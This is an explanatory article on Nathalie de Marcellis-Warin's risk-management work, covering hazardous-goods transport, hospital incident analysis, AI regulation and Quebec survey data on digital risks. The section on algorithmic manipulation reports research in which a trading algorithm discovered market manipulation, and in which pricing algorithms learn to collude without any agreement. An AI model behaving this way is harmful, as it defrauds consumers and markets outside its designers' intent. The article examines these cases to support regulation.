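# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's Risk-Management Approach to AI Governance

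## Who is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, and what does risk management mean in this work?

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a professor of industrial engineering at Polytechnique Montréal and, since September 2026, the chief executive of IVADO, a Montreal consortium for research on artificial intelligence. Her field is risk management, which is how organisations and governments decide what to do about harm that might happen. She spent years studying chemical tankers, industrial sites and hospital errors, nearly always with co-authors, and the concepts in that work predate her interest in AI.

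IVADO's short official biography, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, lists a master's degree in applied mathematics from Aix-Marseille University and a doctorate in management science from the École normale supérieure de Cachan. The doctorate dealt with risk management and insurance, according to CIRANO, the Montreal research centre that she joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000 and led from 2016 to 2026. CIRANO (the Interuniversity Research Centre on the Analysis of Organizations) is a non-profit funded by members' fees, public grants and commissioned research, so many of its studies begin with a problem that a ministry or an industry wants solved. Insurers put a price on losses that have not happened yet, and her insurance training shows in much of her early work there, which applies an insurer's questions (how often does this go wrong, and who pays when it does?) to activities for which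 the answers were scattered or missing.

### Risk, uncertainty and the management cycle

Nine CIRANO researchers, including de Marcellis-Warin, tried to settle what "risk" meant in *Le risque* (Bernard, Aubert and colleagues, 2002). They compared definitions from six fields, from finance to industrial safety. All six had some notion of an event, a probability and the factors that raise or lower it, and several added the size of the impact. They proposed a common definition of risk as the probability of an event together with its impact on whoever bears it, and measured a risk by multiplying the two. They also distinguished the object of study from the party that bears the risk. When the object of study is a factory, for example, the people exposed include its neighbours.

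Bernard and colleagues distinguished uncertainty from risk, following the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved "risk" for cases in which the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for cases in which they are not. They allowed two kinds of probability. An objective probability is a frequency, such as the number of accidents per trip. A subjective probability is a degree of confidence that someone reaches by reasoning from the available evidence. On this view, a situation can count as a risk even without a known frequency, because an informed person can often still estimate the probability. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that data or knowledge may be too thin to support an estimate, so uncertainty covers the cases in which nobody reliably knows the probabilities.

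Risk vocabulary varies too. Bernard and colleagues used "risk management" for the entire process, but noted that health agencies separate risk assessment from risk management to keep their analysts independent of both the people exposed and the officials who decide. Risk assessment means identifying what can go wrong and estimating how likely and how severe it would be. Risk management means choosing and checking measures that avoid the risk (cancel the shipment), reduce it (train the driver), transfer it (buy insurance) or accept it. Monitoring shows whether the measure works, and the results inform the next assessment, so people in the field call the process a cycle. Risk communication, the exchange of information and concerns between experts, authorities and the public, takes place at every stage.

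Risk perception is how serious the public judges a risk to be, which may differ from an expert's estimate. Social acceptability is how far a population favours or opposes a project or technology. People may not accept a project even when experts consider its risk low. The CIRANO Barometer, a recurring survey that de Marcellis-Warin has led since 2011, measures both risk perception and social acceptability. *Perception des risques au Québec* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2017) examined whether acceptability depends on perceived risk, perceived benefit or trust in government.

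### Dangerous goods, and who pays for the accident

The group applied these ideas for years to Quebec's trade in dangerous goods. Storage rules push industrial sites to keep smaller stocks and order more frequent deliveries. De Marcellis-Warin, Peignier and Trépanier (2012), in *Les pratiques organisationnelles de sécurité chez les transporteurs routiers de matières dangereuses*, described this as a transfer of risk from the site to the road. They added that it may even have raised the total risk along the supply chain, since every extra delivery requires another loading and unloading.

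CIRANO surveyed both ends of that chain. Of 490 Quebec users of hazardous materials, 106 replied to a questionnaire, and their answers showed more care over storage than over transport. Leroux, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2010) reported in *Optimizing hazardous materials logistics* that 95.1% always or often stored the materials in dedicated areas, but 52.2% rarely or never analysed the risks of transport and 48.4% never audited the safety of their carriers. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2009) found in *Global Risk Management in the Dangerous Goods Logistics Chain* that about 16% thought a subcontractor's accident would not affect them at all. Under Canadian rules, however, the sender stays responsible until the recipient has unloaded the goods.

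Leroux and colleagues gave reasons for this other than carelessness. When firms subcontract, neither the driver nor the name on the truck is theirs. Safer routes cost money, and in one earlier study the minimum-risk routes were twice as long as the shortest ones. Other parties, including governments and the public, pay part of the cost of an accident. Accidents are also so rare that the firms' share of the risk averaged $0.097 per kilometre driven, or $48.50 for a 500-kilometre trip. Even if a route twice as long eliminated the risk, it would save a firm money only if the extra distance cost less than ten cents a kilometre to drive.

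Their remedy was to do the assessment twice. The standard formula for a route adds up, over its road segments, the probability of an accident on each segment multiplied by the consequences there:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Leroux and colleagues proposed one calculation for the authorities and another for the firm. The first estimates harm to people, the environment and property separately at every link of the chain, including storage. The second converts the losses into money and adds the firm's share to the cost of transport. Each calculation ranks the available options, the rankings usually disagree, and the two sides negotiate using both. The calculations do not determine how the negotiation should end. The choice of formula also matters, because some analysts minimise the number of people exposed and others the chance of any accident, and these measures can favour different roads. Fairness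 can also conflict with reducing the total risk. Leroux and colleagues cite a study in which spreading the risk evenly over a territory raised the total by 35%.

A separate survey of carriers drew 211 replies from 1,450 firms. Nearly 80% named the drive itself as the riskiest phase, whereas Canadian statistics show twice as many accidents during loading and unloading. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2010), in *Transportation of Dangerous Goods in Quebec*, concluded that carriers identify the risk incorrectly. That goes a little too far, because the group's own definition of risk includes severity as well as frequency, and a carrier who pictures a burning tanker on a highway may have the severity right. The survey does show that these professionals' perception of their own trade differs from the accident frequencies. The response rate was 14.6%, so it is also possible that the more safety-minded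 firms were the ones that answered. Peignier, De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2013) later applied the monitoring step of the risk-management cycle in *A self-assessment tool for identifying best risk management practices*, where they merged the survey with the carriers' safety files and built a spreadsheet that helps a firm pick practices suited to its size and cargo.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that a tanker trip carries one chance in 100,000 of a serious accident, and that the accident would cost $10 million in all. The probability is not outlandish: de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier's 2010 note gives 396 accidents in 2009 against some 30 million shipments a year, or about one in 76,000. The expected loss is the probability times the loss:

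0.00001 × $10,000,000 = $100 per trip

Now a supplier offers a better valve that halves the chance of an accident, saving $50 per trip on average. The valve is worth buying if it costs $30 per trip, but at $60 the money would do more good elsewhere. Leroux and colleagues adopt a principle based on the same comparison of costs and benefits. It says that a risk should be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", since only halting industry would bring it to zero.

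But the carrier pays for the valve. If it bears a quarter of the loss, the valve saves it $12.50 per trip and costs it $30, so it will rationally decline, even though society as a whole would gain. A penalty, a liability rule or a direct requirement to fit the valve can close the gap between the carrier's interest and society's.

Expected loss also treats a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $100. The two are not the same for a small haulier that the accident would bankrupt, which is why carriers insure. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues note in the 2012 report that Quebec law requires carriers of dangerous goods to hold $2 million of liability cover, twice what it requires of other carriers.

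Finally, suppose the accident probability can only be narrowed to between one in a million and one in 10,000. The valve then saves between $5 and $500 per trip. The formula still works, but because the valve's $30 price falls within that range, the result can't show whether it is worth buying.

### Learning from errors in hospitals

In 2003, Quebec collected no figures on accidents in care, although a 1999 American report had put deaths from such accidents in US hospitals at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. A Quebec law of December 2002 obliged professionals to report incidents and accidents, and the health ministry commissioned CIRANO to work out how hospitals should analyse them. In *Analyse des événements indésirables liés à la prestation des soins de santé*, de Marcellis-Warin and Dufour (2003) adapted a model that the nuclear industry used for learning from incidents into an analysis grid, after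 consulting hospital staff and outside experts. For both injuries and near misses, an investigator uses the grid to record the human, technical and organisational causes, how long the fault lay hidden, how long staff took to notice it and how long they took to recover.

In one of De Marcellis-Warin and Dufour's examples, a resident swaps two patients' files, and the doctor, who does not notice, injects a drug to which the patient is allergic. They traced the chain of events backwards and asked at each link which defence should have stopped the error, instead of simply blaming the doctor. A year earlier, Bernard and colleagues had calculated the probability of a chain of events by multiplying the probabilities of its links, each taken given the one before. If staff swap files once in 1,000 consultations, for example, and the identity check misses one swap in 50, a patient is treated from the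 wrong file once in 50,000 consultations. A check that misses only one swap in 100 halves that probability, even if staff swap files just as often.

De Marcellis-Warin and Dufour concluded that most adverse events come from failures of the system rather than from one identifiable person, but that hospitals too often looked for the person. They cited the psychologist James Reason for a split of 85% system failures to 15% individual ones. That figure comes from the wider study of accidents in complex systems, not from Quebec wards, and the grid was only entering its pilot phase in four institutions, so the 2003 text makes a reasoned case for the grid but doesn't prove that it prevents harm. Its observations on reporting are more direct. Practice varied between hospitals, and de Marcellis-Warin and Dufour judged that filling in the forms was almost useless where nobody analysed them.

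### What a new AI system lacks

De Marcellis-Warin and Dufour said explicitly that solutions from aviation and nuclear power could largely carry over to health care. The link to AI is less explicit. Bernard and colleagues meant their model to fit any risk in any type of organisation, and de Marcellis-Warin and co-authors apply risk-based rules and precaution to AI in a 2025 article. IVADO's biography and CIRANO's (2026) notice of the new appointment also present the two subjects together, but in the institutions' words. Any specific resemblance between an AI system and a tanker or a hospital ward is an inference from the older studies, as is the comparison below.

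The tanker calculation requires an accident frequency, which Canada has because carriers make millions of similar trips and their accidents are recorded. A new AI system has no such record when it is released. Its developer can measure how often it fails in tests, but only under the conditions the testers thought to try.

Insurers also need losses to have some upper limit. In October 2005, a tanker carrying 60,000 litres of hydrosulfite overturned in Quebec, and the spill caught fire and closed a highway for nearly half a day. The load and the location put rough limits on the possible damage, which is enough for an insurer to work with. An AI model may serve a great many users at once, so one defect produces the same error everywhere the model is used. These losses do not average out as separate road accidents do, and their upper limit is hard to estimate.

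Finally, past frequencies are a guide only while the system stays roughly the same. Tankers change little from one year to the next, but a developer may alter an AI model within months, and by then its users will have found tasks for it that no one had assessed. For AI, the hospital work therefore seems the better guide. De Marcellis-Warin and Dufour could begin that work without a settled accident rate. They needed people to report failures, someone to trace the causes and a way to pass on the lessons. All of this is possible with a system that keeps changing, but it depends on failures being discovered, and some harm will occur before they are.

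If Bernard and colleagues are right that a risk can exist even when its frequency is unknown, none of these gaps makes the risk zero. Experts can still offer subjective probabilities, but their honest estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. In the valve case, that was the difference between saving $5 and saving $500.

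## How should AI be regulated when the probability of harm is unknown?

Governments have to write rules for AI before anyone knows how often it will fail or how badly. De Marcellis-Warin, Frédéric Marty of the French research agency CNRS, and Thierry Warin of the business school HEC Montréal address this problem in *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques. Perspectives économiques et éthiques* (*Revue économique*, 2025). They recommend matching the requirements to the risk of each application, taking precautions against possible catastrophes, and keeping the rules flexible by combining checks before release with sanctions after harm.

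### The argument of the 2025 article

The starting point is proportionality. CIRANO's *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025) describes a framework in which requirements rise with the level of risk that each application poses, to protect individuals without holding back the technology. The same language model might face light rules when it drafts advertising copy and heavy ones when it helps decide which patients see a doctor first.

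That works as long as someone can estimate the risk. When nobody can, the precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay proportionate action against serious harm. Descamps (2024), in *Brève histoire du principe de précaution*, distinguishes precaution, which deals with risks whose probability nobody can assess, from prevention, which deals with known risks. The principle doesn't specify which measure a government should take or how much to spend on it.

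De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues call precaution crucial for anticipating and reducing potentially catastrophic risks. They approach it as economists, who usually treat precaution as a question of when to act. If knowledge will improve and the harm would be permanent, caution now keeps options open, because a regulator can relax a rule later but can't undo a catastrophe.

The last step concerns the form of the rules. Ex ante rules, such as mandatory tests, apply before a product is used, and ex post rules, such as liability or fines, apply after harm occurs. The three economists argue that regulation must stay flexible and combine the two to be effective while still controlling the risks. In the abstract, they present these claims about precaution and flexibility as hypotheses, not measured results.

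They apply the argument to generative AI, which produces text or images, and to "IA consciente", or conscious AI. They do not define conscious AI in the abstract, but they list it among the developments that create emerging risks. They presumably mean risks to people, since CIRANO speaks of safeguarding individuals. Precautions can also be meant to protect the AI. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a principle under which the likelihood that an AI is sentient determines whether people should take such precautions.

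### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, prompted the article. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the Act's rule as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules" and lists four categories. The Act bans unacceptable uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, require risk management, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems face almost no new obligations. The Act sets separate requirements for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

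The rules take effect in stages. The bans began to apply in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August. Another large part, including most of the high-risk rules, was due in August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until the end of 2027 without changing its scope. The delay still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states when the Montreal Economic Institute (IEDM), a free-market think tank, reported the proposal in *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation* (2026).

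De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues ask whether the European approach is adequate for advanced forms of AI, but neither the abstract nor CIRANO's summary contains an answer. Their call for flexibility could support a defence of the Act, which already mixes several kinds of rule, or a complaint that its categories are too rigid.

### Why liability after the fact deters too little

If liability makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes, the firm will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the regulator needs no special knowledge of the technology. The carrier in the tanker example declined a worthwhile valve because it bore only a quarter of the loss. With AI, the gap between the harm a firm causes and the share it pays for can be much wider. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) writes that the well-known risks of AI arguably challenge a traditional liability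 model, and finds it unsurprising that American and European lawmakers turned to risk regulation instead.

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A firm with $50 million in assets plans to release an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A test before release costs $2 million and would halve that chance. Society's expected saving is half a percent of $1 billion, or $5 million, so the test is well worth its price. Whether the firm runs it voluntarily depends on what it expects to pay if things go wrong:

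| What the firm pays after harm | Its expected saving from the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss, every time | $5 million | Yes |
| The whole loss, but victims trace the harm to the firm only half the time | $2.5 million | Yes |
| At most its $50 million in assets, and only half the time | $125,000 | No |

When harm is hard to trace to the firm that caused it, courts can make up for this by doubling the award against any firm they do catch. Larger awards don't help once damages exceed a firm's assets, because a bankrupt firm pays the same whether the judgment is for $100 million or $1 billion.

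Irreversible harm is a further problem, which the table omits. A court can order a firm to compensate its victims, but even full payment can't bring back a life or make leaked medical records private again.

A firm also decides how much to find out about the harm its product might do. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (2025) models a firm that balances innovation against learning about potential harms, while the regulator often acts only after the product is on the market. Regulation leads to an efficient result in some of the model's scenarios, so late action doesn't always fail. But a firm that expects to avoid paying for most of the harm it causes has little reason to learn how large that harm could be.

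Checks beforehand also have costs. Every developer pays for the test, including those whose systems would never have hurt anyone, and a fixed cost of $2 million is harder on a small firm than a large one. In the example, the test is worth its price to society only if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.4%. If the test also delays the release and users lose $3 million of benefits, the threshold rises to 1%. As with the tanker valve, the calculation can't show whether the test is worthwhile if experts can only place the chance between 0.01% and 1%.

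Combining the two kinds of rule can work better than using either alone. Suppose the regulator lets the firm release the system to 1% of its intended users at first. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the worst case falls to $10 million, which the firm can pay, so liability again gives it a reason to prevent harm. The trial also produces evidence about the unknown probability of harm. This approach fails for harm that takes years to appear or that a single user could cause. It is an inference from the economics, and de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues do not propose it in their abstract.

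### Earlier work on manipulation by algorithm

The case for acting early goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* (de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how companies mislead and steer their customers. The paper opens with the video-conferencing company Zoom, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused of overstating its encryption and of installing software on users' computers that circumvented other companies' protections. Zoom settled in November 2020 and promised a security programme. Its daily users had already grown from 10 million in 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. One FTC commissioner, Rohit Chopra, dissented because he thought the deception had also distorted competition, and a security programme does nothing for rivals that lost customers to Zoom as a result.

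Much of the paper concerns dark patterns, meaning designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Some hide a fee until the last page, while others make it hard to cancel or show a false countdown. In an experiment the paper cites, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested such designs on 1,762 American internet users. Mild dark patterns raised the share who accepted a data-protection plan from 11% to 26%, and aggressive ones raised it to 42%. This is good evidence that the designs work. The paper also claims that AI makes them more powerful by predicting each person's weaknesses and the right moment to exploit them. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument and other authors' reports rather than a new experiment.

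De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues gave several reasons why sanctions after the fact are weak here. Consumers often can't see the manipulation even after buying the product, and those who notice a loss may blame themselves. The practices also fall between data protection, consumer protection and competition law, so an authority that specialises in one of these may miss them. Pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms, which leaves investigators with no intention to prove.

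An AI system can cause harm that nobody intended. The paper cites a 2020 simulation by Mizuta in which a trading algorithm's best strategy turned out to be market manipulation, although its designer had not planned it. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues concluded that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, should fall on whoever controls the operation and benefits from it. This solves the problem of intention, but it doesn't help a victim who never notices the harm, and a victim can't collect more than the firm owns.

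The 2020 paper already combined ex ante and ex post controls, five years before the *Revue économique* article. Before deployment, a regulator could place competing firms' pricing algorithms in a simulated market and measure how quickly, and under what conditions, they converge on collusive prices. The regulator and the firms would then agree on limits, such as how often a price may change. After deployment, authorities would search market data for suspicious patterns, as they already do with high-frequency trading, and a company flagged this way would have to show that its behaviour had an innocent explanation.

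The proposal for self-regulation, a trust index, is less convincing. Companies would be scored through a weighted questionnaire on their data, security, transparency, ethics and legal compliance. An independent expert would check some of the answers against company documents, and investors and consumers could see the published scores. Eva Thelisson, one of the paper's four authors, belongs to the AI Transparency Institute, which developed the index. The sample scores are illustrations, and the paper offers no evidence that companies with high scores manipulate their customers less. A voluntary index may also attract mainly companies with little to hide. The paper leaves open whether the index would be enough and says legislation is probably indispensable.

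Two years later, the same four authors were warier of rules imposed in advance. De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and colleagues (2022), *Artificial intelligence and consumer manipulations*, warned that ex ante regulation and transparency requirements might be insufficient or even counterproductive. They put more hope in self-assessment by companies, modelled on corporate social responsibility, and in counter-algorithms that work for the consumer, such as a tool that buys a product once its price drops below a limit the user has set. But their 2020 paper had already noted that the people most exposed to manipulation are the least likely to use such tools.

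### Can proportionate tiers and precaution fit together?

Tiers are in tension with precaution because they require someone to rank risks, while precaution is for risks that nobody can measure. IEDM lists the impossibility of quantifying risk among the pitfalls of the European law. This overstates the problem with tiers, because a regulator can put an application in a high tier based on how severe the harm could be, without estimating its probability. Most people would consider a system that controls a power grid riskier than one that recommends films.

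Severity alone is a poor guide, though. Someone can imagine a disaster for almost any capable system, and if that were enough, almost every such system would end up in the top tier and regulation would no longer be proportionate. Precaution therefore requires some evidence that the harm is possible, even if that evidence is too thin to yield a probability. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues do not say in their abstract how much evidence is enough, and CIRANO's summary mentions proportionality but not precaution.

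Tiers can also leave out the kind of harm that precaution is meant for. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that the AI Act bans "unacceptable" uses but doesn't directly address the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that international law already obliges states to act on this possibility, based on the precautionary principle and the right to life. They acknowledge that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. Their case rests on the size of the loss and uncertainty about its probability, the same combination that leads de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues to precaution.

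Risk tiers based only on the harm to each person will miss small harms that add up across many people, so a regulator also has to count the people affected. In a note to the 2022 article, de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues placed the manipulative algorithms they were studying in the third category of the draft AI Act, which imposes transparency duties for less significant risks. But a design that tricks ten million people out of $5 each, to use invented figures, does $50 million of damage, and hardly any of them would sue.

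### Do fixed categories suit general-purpose systems?

A large language model has more uses than its developer can list, whereas a hiring tool has one. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that risk frameworks built on precaution suited older "big data" systems but fit generative models poorly. It recommends case-based rules for specific applications. This has something in common with the approach of de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues, whose requirements, as CIRANO describes them, also depend on the risk of each application.

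A weakness of both positions is that duties attached only to the application fall mainly on the business that uses the model, which may have no access to the model's training or internal tests. The AI Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models in an attempt to close this gap.

In *Transformation de la réglementation à l'ère de l'IA* (2023), the Canadian research organisation CIFAR makes the broader complaint that governments concentrate on reducing harms and mitigating risks. Sandusky explains on CIFAR's website that the report treats AI as a general-purpose technology that affects regulation itself, and that it recommends more flexible tools, such as regulatory impact analysis. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues also want flexibility, but neither their abstract nor CIRANO's summary explains how to classify a model whose uses nobody can foresee. Flexibility alone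 doesn't solve this problem, because rules that change with every new use leave developers guessing about next year's obligations.

### Does precaution ignore the benefits it delays?

Critics of precaution say it overlooks the harm from waiting. *Regulating AI*, AEI's interview with the researcher Bronwyn Howell, argues that uncertain outcomes may be good as well as bad, and that early constraints also stop good developments. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Canada’s AI strategy needs to avoid excessive precaution* makes a similar case for Canada. It recommends that regulators prevent clearly defined harms under broad principles, as Canadian banking regulation does, and avoid prescriptive rules that depend on knowing in advance who will cause harm.

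The objection succeeds against a regulator who demands proof of safety before allowing anything, but it is weaker against one who takes proportionate precautions, because that regulator has to weigh each measure's drawbacks, including the benefits people lose while they wait. CIRANO says that the 2025 framework supports technological advancement, and the 2020 paper praised AI's "extraordinary promises", so de Marcellis-Warin and her co-authors clearly don't want to stop the technology. But these are statements of intent, and neither the abstract nor CIRANO's summary gives a method for weighing forgone benefits.

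Much depends on whether people can later recover what they lose. If a city gets a better traffic system a year late, it loses a year of shorter journeys and little else. But if a patient dies while a good diagnostic tool awaits approval, the loss is permanent, so the economic argument for precaution applies to delaying the tool as well as to approving it. A regulator has to choose between approval and delay even without knowing the probability of either loss. Limited trials shorten the wait and expose fewer people to possible harm, but they don't remove that choice.

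Kaminski objects in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation tries to improve a technology when regulators should sometimes ask whether anyone ought to use it at all. The AI Act partly addresses this objection by banning a short list of uses. De Marcellis-Warin and colleagues don't address it directly in their abstract, but CIRANO lists social acceptability among the ethical challenges that the article explores, which leaves some room for the public to refuse a use outright.

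## What do the surveys show about how Quebecers perceive AI and digital risks?

A government needs to know what the public thinks about AI if the public may refuse some uses of it outright. The CIRANO Barometer's recent results on digital issues are fairly steady. More than half of Quebecers see a great risk to the confidentiality of their data and few trust the government to manage it, yet about two thirds favour connected devices such as smart watches. The published results on AI itself date from 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. They are also harder to interpret, because Quebecers look worried or relaxed depending on which answers one counts.

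### How the Barometer works

For *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) surveyed 1,004 adults online from 25 to 28 August 2025. The polling firm Léger drew people at random from its online panel until it had filled quotas for region, age and sex. Of the 1,624 people it contacted, 61.8% took part. The researchers then used census figures to weight the answers by age, sex, region, mother tongue, education and the presence of children. If a group makes up 6% of the sample but 12% of the population, weighting makes each member's answers count about double.

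The Barometer has five measures:

| Measure | What respondents judge | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Ten broad categories of risk | The one or two that worry them most, for themselves and for Quebec |
| Perceived risk | 57 issues | 1 (negligible) to 5 (very great) |
| Trust | How the government manages the same 57 issues | 1 (none at all) to 5 (complete) |
| Perceived benefit | 22 of the issues | 1 (not at all beneficial) to 5 (very beneficial) |
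| Social acceptability | The same 22 issues | 1 (very favourable) to 4 (completely opposed) |

The questions about benefits and acceptability cover fewer issues because it makes no sense to rate the benefits of some risks, such as floods. The acceptability question has no middle answer, so respondents must lean one way or say that they don't know. "Government" means the federal and provincial governments together, so a low trust score doesn't show which government people distrust.

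The averages leave out everyone who answers "don't know". This hardly matters for cyberattacks, where 5% could not rate the risk, but it matters for cryptocurrencies (23%) and nanotechnologies (32%).

Respondents can also rate a risk as high without naming it as a top worry. Only 9% put technological innovations, a category that includes computer viruses and identity theft, among their top personal worries, and 6% chose it as a top worry for Quebec as a whole, the lowest share of the ten categories. Yet 55% rated the risk of cyberattacks as great or very great. Respondents could rate any number of issues as risky but could choose only two categories of worry, and the economy (48%) and the health system (43%) accounted for nearly half of the personal choices.

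With 1,000 respondents, even a perfectly random sample has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a change of one or two points between editions means little. An online panel also leaves out people who are not online, and weighting can't correct for that. People aged 75 and over made up 6.3% of the 2025 sample but about 12% of Quebec's adults, and those who answered are probably more at ease with technology than others their age.

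### What goes with acceptance?

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier compare the averages for the 22 issues and find that people accept the projects they consider most beneficial. The issues they oppose combine high perceived risk with low trust in the government. The exception is cryptocurrencies, which respondents oppose despite rating their risk as moderate. The researchers also find that, for each of the 57 issues, trust falls as perceived risk rises.

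A rough calculation from the published averages for the 22 issues gives a correlation with acceptability of about 0.99 for perceived benefit, 0.88 for trust and −0.60 for perceived risk, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Perceived risk is the weakest predictor of the three. For example, Quebecers rate public transport and shale gas exploration as almost equally risky (averages of 3.05 and 3.07), but 82% favour the first and 27% the second.

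A correlation of 0.99 is suspiciously high, though. People may treat "is it beneficial?" and "are you in favour?" as nearly the same question. The questionnaire also encourages consistent answers by reminding respondents, just before they give their position, that they have rated the risks and benefits. These correlations are also across issues, not across individuals, so they can't show that a person who sees more benefit in a project is more likely to accept it.

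For mining, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier analyze individual responses to explain who wants Quebec to rely more on its mineral resources. They use a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an answer while holding the others constant. Seeing mining as beneficial multiplies the odds of agreeing by 3.6, which would raise an even chance to 78%. Trusting the government to manage mining multiplies the odds by 2.1, and seeing a great risk multiplies them by 0.6.

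Benefit probably matters more than trust, but this isn't certain because the ranges of uncertainty around the first two figures overlap (2.1 to 6.4 for benefit, 1.3 to 3.5 for trust). The model also includes being in favour of mining as an explanatory factor, which may hide part of the effect of the others. Applying the result to AI would be a guess, because AI systems, unlike mines, are unfamiliar.

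### Digital risks from 2018 to 2025

AI is not one of the Barometer's 57 issues. The nearest ones are data confidentiality, cyberattacks, cryptocurrencies and connected objects, with these results for 2025:

| Issue | Average risk (out of 5) | See a great or very great risk | Average trust (out of 5) | Rather or completely trust the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | 3.73 | 56% | 2.45 | 15% |
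| Cyberattacks | 3.71 | 55% | 2.39 | 14% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2.89 | 23% | 2.28 | 11% |
| Connected objects | 2.87 | 26% | 3.01 | 29% |

Data confidentiality and cyberattacks rank 15th and 16th for perceived risk, well below crowded emergency rooms (4.32) but slightly above energy prices and immigration. CIRANO (2025) notes that trust is lowest on the issues people consider riskiest, and data confidentiality and cyberattacks broadly fit this pattern.

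Connected objects are among only five issues on which average trust exceeds 3. Respondents rate their benefits (3.20) above their risks, and 65% are in favour of them. The question on data confidentiality, however, mentions data that leaks through connected objects. People seem to judge the devices by their usefulness and to treat the loss of data as a separate harm. If they think about AI in the same way, a question about "AI assistants" would produce a very different level of worry from a question about "what AI companies do with your data".

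The share of Quebecers who see a great risk to data confidentiality has barely changed. It was 55% in 2018, 58% in 2021, 57% in 2022 and 56% in 2025. The share who see a great risk of cyberattacks rose from 48% in 2018 to 60% in 2021, then fell to 57% in 2022 and 55% in 2025. ChatGPT came out between the last two editions and had no visible effect on either series. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier warn that the pandemic artificially inflated some worries in 2021, along with trust in the government on some issues, so 2018 is the better baseline.

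A scandal about a government computer system had little effect on these figures either. In 2023, the troubled launch of SAAQclic, the online platform of Quebec's automobile insurance board, caused long queues and left thousands of people without essential services. A public inquiry was questioning ministers about it while the 2025 survey was under way. Yet trust in the government on cyberattacks and data confidentiality was two points higher than in 2022, which is within the margin of error. The share of respondents who put the management of public projects among Quebec's most worrying risks, however, rose from 9% to 16%. Respondents may have seen the affair as bad management rather than as a digital risk.

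De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier advise watching technological innovations with moderate perceived risk and low trust, because an unexpected event could turn opinion against them. By their averages, this group includes nanotechnologies, the use of genetics in health care, and cryptocurrencies.

### Other people's jobs

CIRANO surveyed 1,013 Quebecers about AI in April 2018. According to CIRANO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), 53% expected AI to cause many job losses, but only 17% thought they could lose their own job to it. Similarly, 61% expected AI to change workers' tasks, but only 26% expected it to change their own.

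These answers are consistent. If 17% of workers did lose their jobs, the people who predicted many job losses would be right. The 17% may also understate the worry among workers, because CIRANO describes the whole sample as representative of the population, which includes retired people, and gives no separate figure for workers.

Skilled and manual workers were the most likely to fear for their own jobs (27%), compared with 11% of university graduates. Anglophones were also more likely to have this fear (22%) than francophones (15%). Respondents expected home automation, manufacturing and medicine to benefit most from AI, which suggests that many pictured AI as robots and smart thermostats. Now that AI writes text and computer code, graduates may worry more about their jobs than they did in 2018.

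CIRANO also asked what the government should do. Support for workers who lose their jobs to new technology came first, at 54%, with no difference by income, region, education or language. Protection of personal data followed at 47%, and money for companies to train their staff at 34%. Since 61% said they were willing to take training themselves, de Marcellis-Warin concluded that Quebecers seemed more curious than worried about AI.

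### How 53% became 82%

Seven years later, *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) gave a darker picture. It used surveys of 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021, almost certainly the Barometer's own. It reported "constant concern" about AI: 82% were concerned about job losses, 89% about changes in people's work, 86% about the dehumanisation of services, and 87% each about privacy and cyberattacks. It also found a modest rise in the perceived benefits of AI, such as efficiency.

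It is unclear from the abstract which answers these percentages include. CIRANO's 2018 figure for job losses was 53%, and opinion would have had to change enormously by 2021 for the figure for both surveys to reach 82%. More likely, Kouloukoui and colleagues included people who "moderately" agree, the middle answer on the five-point scale.

The Barometer's annexes support this reading. In 2021, 58% of respondents rated the risk to data confidentiality as great or very great and 29% rated it as medium, for a total of 87%. The total for cyberattacks was also 87%, with 60% rating the risk as great or very great and 27% as medium.

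The paper's figures for trust in the government, 12% on cybersecurity and 13% on privacy, seem to leave the middle answer out. In the Barometer, the share who "rather" or "completely" trust the government was 10% on both issues in 2018, and 13% and 14% in 2021. If so, the paper counts the top three answers for risk and only the top two for trust. The choice makes a large difference, as the 2021 data show:

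| 2021 Barometer | Cyberattacks | Data confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Great or very great risk | 60% | 58% |
| At least a medium risk | 87% | 87% |
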